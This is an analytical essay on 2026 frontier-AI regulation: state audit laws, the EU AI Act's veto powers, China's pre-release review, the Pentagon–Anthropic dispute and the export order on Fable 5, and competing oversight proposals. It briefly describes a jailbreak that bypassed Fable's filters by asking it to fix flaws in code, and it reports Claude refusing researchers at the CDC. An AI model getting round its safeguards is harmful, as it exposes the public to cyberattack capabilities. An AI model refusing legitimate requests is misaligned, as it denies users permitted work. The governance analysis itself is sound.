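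Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require that they be read on its premises and can forbid note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explains any material deviations, and assesses whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real authority.

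An audit would have helped when OpenAI cleared Astra for release without naming who had decided. The auditor could have asked for the advisory group's recommendation and checked it against the framework. Outsiders might still not have learned who decided, because the developer redacts both the published report and the copy it sends to the state. The auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays, will therefore often know more than the Attorney General.

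An auditor who thinks a threshold is dangerously high can recommend better procedures, but its job under the Act is to check whether the developer followed the law, which lets the developer choose the threshold. A company with a vague framework could therefore get a clean report every year.

Finding auditors may also be hard. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors and compliance consultants may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act demands. If only a handful of firms qualify, each will rely heavily on a few large clients, and banning fees that depend on the audit's result won't stop the firms from wanting to be hired again.

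### What the European Commission can overrule

Under the Code of Practice, a developer also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. For each serious risk it has identified, it defines tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It explains why those tiers are appropriate, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. Every signatory must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

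The AI Act's requirements described so far are much like California's, though more detailed. The two laws differ in what happens if officials disagree with the developer. The AI Act gives the European Commission four powers, which work roughly in sequence.

The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. It can evaluate the model under Article 92 if these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. A panel of scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission an alert.

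Article 93 gives the Commission its veto. The Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can also ask the developer to add safeguards. The Act describes these as requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue". If the developer then offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

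The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. The Commission must hear the developer before fining it, and the developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. SB 53 limits the penalty for one violation to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

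This is adequacy assurance backed by a sanction, because the Commission can find fault with a developer that has followed its own framework perfectly. However, the check usually comes late, because a developer doesn't need permission to launch. Under the Code, it sends its safety report to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release, or sometimes a few weeks later, so officials may not start reading it until customers already have the model. If the developer has published the weights by then, a recall order may be useless.

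The Commission could first use these powers on 2 August 2026. The opening months are little guide to how firmly it will act, because it would normally request information, evaluate the model and perhaps hold a dialogue before ordering a withdrawal, and these early steps can take place without publicity. The Act also sets no general deadline for the Commission to object to a release, whereas a British minister has four weeks to veto a Scottish bill. Developers therefore cannot be certain that silence means the Commission will not object, and officials are under no pressure to decide quickly.

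### California's route for private verifiers

Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September 2026 that try to create a profession of AI auditors. SB 813 introduces the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that California's Government Operations Agency accredits to check a developer's safety practices. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its accreditation criteria and its procedures for suspending or removing an IVO.

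Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and stays independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from those companies if, as in Illinois, the fees don't depend on its findings. Engineers from competing AI companies sit with safety experts on the working groups that advise the agency, so the industry will help choose the standards for its own examiners.

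An IVO decides how to measure a model's risks and what to conclude from the results. It cannot hold up a release, and no developer has to hire one. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a voluntary framework.

A favourable audit has a modest legal effect. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit conducted under a standard identified through the new law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show the audit to a jury, and the victim can argue that it was superficial. Even this effect is uncertain, because the signed text contains a good deal about criteria for auditors but very little about which standards an audit of a model would have to follow.

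The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. The bill was much stronger at first. The earlier digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the Attorney General would have appointed private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

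That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as issuers of securities could with credit-rating agencies before 2008. It would also have made it harder for injured people to prove their case. Legislators removed the presumption and later dropped a plan for a new state commission. A version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee examined still included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of legal compliance. The signed version has no such standard. After these changes, the law protects victims better, but developers have much less to gain from submitting to an IVO.

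The second law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors in general. From 1 January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a state register may offer or carry out covered AI audits in California. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

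SB 813 covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to be audited. The first compulsory audits of frontier developers will therefore be under Illinois law in 2028, a year before California's register becomes compulsory. An IVO could presumably carry out those audits, which may become the new profession's main source of work.

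### China's review before a service opens

In China, a new chatbot in practice cannot open to the public until the regulator accepts the company's filing. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if it offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted 302 services.

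The company tests its own model against pass marks set by the state. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with threats to the political order, and most concern the content of a model's answers. The company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.

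For these services, the Chinese state decides how much risk is acceptable and whether to allow release, while American states leave those decisions to developers. It can express its limits as percentages because testers can count a chatbot's bad answers, which they cannot do with catastrophes. The state also uses these limits to enforce censorship, an example of the danger that officials who control releases will use their power for purposes other than safety.

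The Chinese measures don't apply to research or internal use that never reaches the public. A company could train a model with dangerous hacking abilities and use it on its own systems without filing anything under the measures. For such internal use, China's rules require less than California's.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Each of the Western laws uses an amount of computing power to determine what it covers. Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue against this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They propose that the law instead identify the large companies at the frontier, for instance by their annual spending on AI research and development, and regulate how those companies behave.

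They argue that training compute has become a worse guide to danger because developers can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer when it answers, which training compute doesn't measure. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more and more companies whose models are nowhere near the frontier. They also argue that theft of research secrets, careless internal use and sabotage by an insider are failures of an organisation, and that a rule that applies when a particular model is released may take effect too late to prevent them.

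SB 53 and its two successors already take this approach in part. They use revenue as well as compute to decide which companies have the heaviest duties, and they require information about a company's internal governance. But because revenue measures sales, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product would avoid the heaviest duties, however advanced its models were. A test based on research spending would cover such a laboratory.

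The main objection to a law aimed only at companies that spend heavily is that smaller ones can also build dangerous models. A small company can start with a model whose weights someone else has published, or train its own on the outputs of a better one, and get close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost. California's legislature anticipated this and wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is more persuasive for training, security and internal use, where the conduct of the largest companies matters most, than for release. A dangerous model is just as dangerous to the public when a company of thirty people releases it, so a state that wants a say over releases still needs some test of the model itself.

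## Government orders to AI developers without a dedicated law, February to August 2026

The United States has no federal law like California's or the EU's that sets safety duties for frontier developers. Federal officials still tried to overrule developers several times in 2026, using laws on military purchasing and exports or simply asking. In February the Pentagon acted against Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with its models, but from April the White House and the Commerce Department tried to limit how widely Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released new models.

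### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms always barred the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Despite these limits, the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

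That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made surveillance possible in ways existing law had not anticipated. The first argument rests on a developer's knowledge of its model, while the second is about what the law should allow, which a company has no special claim to decide. But the Pentagon could avoid both limits by buying from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

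On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the department would be treating Claude as both too dangerous to use and essential to national security.

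Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it in alarm, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

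Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during military operations. He added that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the memorandum's date, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

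### Two courts on the same dispute

Hegseth had used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. One, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers similar acts by "any person".

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. By then the government had backed away from its argument that Anthropic could access a model the military was already using. Lin held that officials had punished the company for its speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand and misapplied the 2010 law. In her view the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but it had used the government's sovereign power, not just a customer's power over its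 contracts.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court had refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing possible financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), and resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour. It read the law to mean that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

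The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin's findings make this evidence look weak. The only refusals she discussed were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. As for the objection, the majority may have meant an incident Lin described in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

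The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. Hegseth's threat gives this finding some support, because he made it two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract. But Michael's memorandum listed the company's conduct in the press as a reason the risk had increased, so it is hard to accept that speech played no part.

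The majority's treatment of procedure is more worrying for other developers. It excused the Pentagon's failure to hear Anthropic first because a hearing "would not have affected" the decision, a phrase that The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes from Anthropic's petition. That reasoning lets officials skip the hearing whenever they have already made up their minds, even though companies most need a hearing in those cases.

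Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely. In the meantime, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own contracts, but Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider measures.

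Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon by arguing that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. This is a good reason not to buy Claude for a weapons system, but it doesn't justify making a company that sells boots to the army stop using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's announcement did.

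The ruling could affect other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out. A developer that wants military contracts therefore has a reason to drop its limits before the government asks. Google accepted "all lawful uses" in a Pentagon agreement in the spring, which angered some of its employees, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

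### From a request in April to an executive order in June

On 7 April, while both lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that Anthropic did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in important software. At the end of the month the White House asked Anthropic not to extend access further.

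Officials reportedly worried that the model's abilities would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government. The second concern was less about safety than about the government's own use of the model.

No law gave the White House power to block the expansion, and developers had no published threshold for when to expect such a request. Anthropic could in theory have refused. Transformer noted that the government's leverage was the threat of making a bad relationship worse, and Anthropic by then had two months' experience of the harm that could do.

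Official policy was still against regulation. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes a draft executive order that would have let developers voluntarily share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The draft expressly ruled out licences and penalties. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, passed on the industry's objections by phone. Trump then said the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

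Twelve days later, on 2 June, he signed an order on AI innovation and security after all. It created a way for developers and the government to cooperate voluntarily on releasing frontier models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a compulsory order.

### The export-control letter of 12 June

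The order concerned two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, was available to a limited group, while Fable 5 had filters against misuse and was open to the public. Before Fable's release, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its filters. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

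At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad.

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. Export controls usually apply to published categories of goods, but the Commerce Department can also tell a company in an unpublished letter that a particular transaction needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department does this fairly often to stop semiconductor firms from supplying particular Chinese customers.

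Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

According to Mayer Brown, he used them in several new ways. The department treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas a 2025 rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered only model weights. It also treated remote use of the model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that letting customers use software over the internet without receiving its code was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

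The order's worldwide reach seems the hardest part to defend. The military intelligence power applies to particular countries, but the letter required the same licence for an accountant in Toronto as for an intelligence officer in Beijing.

Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, and many people used its models indirectly, through other companies' software. It therefore shut off both models for everyone the same day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned the companies whose software used the models that they, too, might need to check who was behind each request. Although the order was about foreigners, it had the effect of a recall, and no federal statute expressly gives the department the power to recall AI models.

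The two sides describe the danger very differently. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, someone had bypassed Fable's filters by asking the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws. The company reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

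Press reports described a more serious problem. They said a US company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the filters and reach Fable's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. A news report reposted on skybrian-links named Amazon among the companies that gave warnings. Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company had lost its main new product and had a strong incentive to play down the problem. Outsiders could not tell which account was right without the government's evidence.

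### The end of the controls and the limits on GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if the danger depends on who uses the model, because Anthropic could choose Mythos's users but had opened Fable to everyone.

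The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, set up research teams to work on the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Most of these promises concern future models, so they do little to explain why a model that was too dangerous on 12 June was acceptable on 30 June.

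OpenAI had meanwhile accepted limits on GPT-5.6 without an order. It first showed the government what the model could do. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected wider access within weeks.

Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. The similar limits soon placed on a rival's model, GPT-5.6, count against this. Still, only Anthropic received a compulsory order, and according to Bove it had first resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A developer deciding whether to refuse the next request would have seen that refusing might lead to a compulsory order.

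### Who could review the order

Anthropic could apply for licences, but the department had not published the requirements a model had to meet. A lawsuit would also have been difficult. The export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the law people normally use to challenge arbitrary agency actions, so a challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

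Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order, arguing in part that the department lacked the authority to issue it. But the controls lasted only 18 days. Even in the Pentagon case, where Lin moved quickly, her first order came 17 days after Anthropic sued. A government that withdraws an order this soon may never have to defend it in court, and can use the same legal theory again for the next model.

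Congress had little more effect in the time available. Members wrote to the department on 18 June to ask which legal powers it was relying on, how it had evaluated the models and whether it had consulted other agencies as required (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Publishing an order would have made this information available on the first day. Lutnick had no duty comparable to that of a British minister, who must give reasons when vetoing a Scottish bill.

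### Speed, standards and expertise

The best defence of the June order is that the government might have had very little time. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If its filters had failed, attackers could have started using it within hours, long before an agency could publish a rule or hold a hearing. Mayer Brown, though critical of the legal reasoning, thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

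Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, criticised the April request as improvised but argued that private companies shouldn't decide alone how to deploy abilities that affect national security. That is a good argument for giving the government the final decision, but officials should still explain what they decide.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, had been an AI adviser in Trump's White House and considered the danger serious. But he thought the government had created a licensing system while calling it voluntary. *What Should Be Done*, his late-June essay in Hyperdimensional, argued that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval, including the officials who gave it. Ball expected those officials to refuse every general release of a model as capable as Mythos until they had a standard. He prefaced the essay with a note that it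 did not express OpenAI's views, which suggests he had a connection to a company with a stake in the question.

His prediction proved wrong within days, when Fable became publicly available again. But no standard was published with it, which supports the rest of his argument. OpenAI could learn from Anthropic's experience that cooperating was wise, but not how strong its filters had to be.

Ball also doubted that the government had the expertise to write a good standard. The obvious body for the job was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models and belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order. According to Ball, senior officials had dismissed CAISI's new director, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him. For much of the period after Mythos appeared, the remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order and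 could not even communicate with other agencies.

If those reports are right, the department restricted a model while its own specialists were barred from helping. The government as a whole knew more, since it had taken part in testing Fable's filters before the release and the National Security Agency was already using Mythos. But there is no sign that the people who had tested the model advised Lutnick on the order.

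Delaying a model's release has drawbacks for safety as well as for business. Ball pointed out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months, before rivals catch up, and that they improve their filters by watching how large numbers of people use the model. He also feared that only the government and a few powerful companies would be able to use the best models. That would be a serious objection to permanent limits, but it is weaker against a delay of a few weeks, because giving a model to software defenders first lets them repair flaws before attackers can look for them. Anthropic had given the same reason for holding Mythos back.

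While complying with the June order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". None of the three state laws gives the government this power.

The company's argument about jailbreaks is less convincing. It warned that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model, since none can prevent all of them. That is probably true, but a sensible standard would depend on what the jailbreak lets someone do. The same weakness matters more in a model that can break into a bank than in one that can only describe how banks defend themselves.

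A statutory process would also have to work within hours and keep some evidence secret, because publishing a jailbreak would show people how to use it. Officials could show the evidence to the developer and a judge in private and publish their reasons in general terms. Several proposals for emergency powers later in 2026 addressed this problem.

Such a process would also help the government. In February the president had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and in June his administration forced the company's best model off the market. As with Florida's takeover of Disney's district, even people who thought the step might be justified had grounds to suspect the motive, and the Commerce Department had published no reasons for them to check.

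## The 2026 proposals for a permanent division of decisions

Between June and August 2026, developers and policy specialists published six detailed plans that could replace improvised orders like the one Anthropic received in June. All six would have someone outside the company check frontier models, or at least the company's procedures. They differ on what should happen when the outsider finds a problem, and on how much of the checking the state can delegate.

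OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, gives the main testing role to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published on 25 June, proposes an industry-funded "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body with stricter tests than Google's in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

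The other two plans came from outside the companies. On 30 July Thomas published his design for a self-regulatory organization (SRO). In August Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which keeps more decisions with the government than any of the other plans.

| Plan | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can block a release | Who covers internal deployment | Who punishes |
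|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Congress; CAISI develops testing methods | CAISI before release; private assessors periodically | Nobody | Private assessors, who report to CAISI | Left open |
| Anthropic | Developer, within duties set by law | Developer and an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | Developer, in its risk reports | Agency, by seeking fines |
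| Google | FARO; developers' own frameworks until it has standards | Developer; auditors check procedures yearly | Not stated | Not mentioned | Not stated |
| Hassabis | Standards body | Standards body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass the body's tests | Not mentioned | Not stated |
| Thomas | SRO, with its supervisor's approval | SRO | SRO, through compulsory tests; supervisor may suspend a released model | SRO, with the same tests | SRO in lesser cases, supervisor in serious ones |
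| ARI | Federal regulator | Government, later with private verifiers | Government, subject to a court | Government, under the same rules | Government |

### Whether anyone could stop a release

OpenAI proposes making a CAISI evaluation compulsory for the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and equipment. CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and could recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

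Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that shares the plan's title, describes the result as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". Khan objects mainly to the deadline, because the test would restrain developers least when CAISI had the most work. A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year, and Khan thinks CAISI would struggle to compete with industry salaries on that budget. A short extension would be safer than automatic permission. The SEC's deadline for FINRA's rules works the same way, but the SEC can correct a bad rule later, whereas some AI releases are irreversible.

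The plan does protect developers from an official who wants to delay a model for political reasons. Khan accepts that this is a legitimate aim, and after the events of February and June 2026, the risk is not just theoretical.

By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release that fails high safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised this as a federal agency with blocking power from the first day. Anthropic's framework is more tentative. It offers legislators several ways to "block or deter" dangerous models and says they could begin with a lighter one.

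In the approach it describes most fully, an agency could act if required reports or evaluations were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines or bar the developer from releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

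Anthropic also lists optional limits on the agency. Under one of these, "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on those four grounds and never on its own assessment of risk. It could punish a careless evaluation but couldn't overrule a careful one that it believed was wrong. A private evaluator engaged by the developer would then largely decide whether safeguards suffice. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, which would make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient evaluator.

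Google asks for less. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own framework and applied appropriate standards. Auditors would check its procedures once a year using standard sets of documents, such as model cards. The company could propose corrections before the audit report became final, and the FARO would receive the report in confidence. Google's summary of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits "voluntary". Google's first stage is therefore weaker than the audits that Illinois has already made compulsory from 2028. Tests of the models themselves would begin once the FARO had adopted technical standards.

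Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews of up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. He doesn't specify who would decide this, or by when. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise timetable for ending the voluntary phase.

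### Models that stay inside the company

A review before public release would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because one of the OpenAI models involved had not been released. The body Hassabis proposes could coordinate a slowdown in development if dangers grew, but neither his plan nor Google's sets rules for a developer's own use of its models.

OpenAI proposes that private assessors certified by CAISI periodically examine "highly capable internal deployments" and report to CAISI. Anthropic's proposal would require a public risk report every six months, covering internal models substantially riskier than the ones customers can use. Under both proposals, the state would know more than it does now, but a dangerous experiment could begin and end between two reports.

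Thomas and ARI each apply the same rules to a model whether it is for customers or the developer's own staff. Under Thomas's design, a model has to pass the SRO's safety tests before the developer uses it internally. ARI defines deployment to include internal use and adds a separate duty to disclose how far a developer has automated its own AI research. Each quarter the developer would report, for instance, what share of its computing power goes to autonomous research and what share of the output a person checks. If the automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have four business days to tell the government.

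ARI proposes separate reports on automated research because it could make models improve faster than the government can revise its standards. It prefers figures an auditor can verify, such as computing power, to developers' estimates of how many researchers the AI replaces. No developer could face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, which would remove one reason to hide bad news. But a filing could still lead to closer examination or stricter standards.

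### What Thomas would do about an idle or captured industry body

An industry body knows enough to write good rules but may not want to. Thomas expects an SRO left to itself to write one set of rules to satisfy the statute and then stop. He would therefore give the supervising agency a combination of FERC's and the SEC's powers. The agency could demand a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline, and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate.

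If the supervisor wanted to limit how long AI agents could run without a person checking them, it could give the SRO, say, 90 days to draft rules. Developers would have a strong reason to make them workable, because otherwise officials who knew less about their systems would write the rules. The SRO would also have a reason to enforce them, because the supervisor could investigate members directly and penalise the SRO for neglecting its duties. Thomas thinks members would also want the SRO to enforce its rules against their rivals.

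A politically motivated supervisor could abuse these powers, so Thomas would confine its rules to subjects listed in the statute and require public comment, stated reasons and judicial review. These safeguards would slow the supervisor, and its threat to impose a rule also depends on having people who can write one competently. Thomas would build the supervisor from the part of CAISI that evaluates models. That part would need rebuilding first, since another CAISI director resigned in July 2026 after about three months in the job, according to Kahn.

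Thomas relies mainly on the board to guard against capture. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and members would elect the industry governors so that no company had a guaranteed seat. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the choice.

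Thomas wants the double majority so that independent governors have the industry's respect. But the double majority also lets the industry keep out anyone likely to be hard on it. Over several rounds of appointments, the board could fill up with people who are formally independent but reliably agreeable, even if no company ever broke a rule. The supervisor's power to refuse weak candidates wouldn't let it install a strong one.

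### ARI's line between compliance and adequacy

ARI separates compliance assurance from adequacy assurance, which it measures against the federal minimum standard. If a framework promises 200 hours of attempts to defeat a model's filters before release, an examiner can check compliance by reading the test records. Judging adequacy means deciding whether 200 hours is enough for a model that could shut down a hospital, which depends partly on how much danger the hospital's patients should have to accept.

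ARI would eventually let accredited private bodies share the task of determining compliance but would never delegate judgments about adequacy. It reasons that compliance is a technical finding made against a fixed text, while judgments about adequacy also shape the next set of public rules.

The distinction won't always be clear. Once the government has published its minimum standard, comparing a framework with it is also partly a check against a fixed text, much of which a competent private examiner could do. Checking compliance can also take considerable judgment if the framework requires only "sufficient" safeguards. ARI's distinction is most useful where the wording leaves room for interpretation, because whoever interprets it is deciding how much risk to allow. The 737 MAX case supports keeping that decision separate from compliance checks, since even a perfect check might have passed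 the aircraft.

The regulator would set the minimum standards and revise them on a fixed cycle, drawing on developers' practices, CAISI's analysis, outside research and the examiners' findings. It could change the required technical measures as the science improved, but it could not lower the level of protection. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next cycle. A careful developer's promise could therefore become binding on its rivals, which would make caution less of a competitive disadvantage than under the state laws.

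### Bringing in private verifiers in three phases

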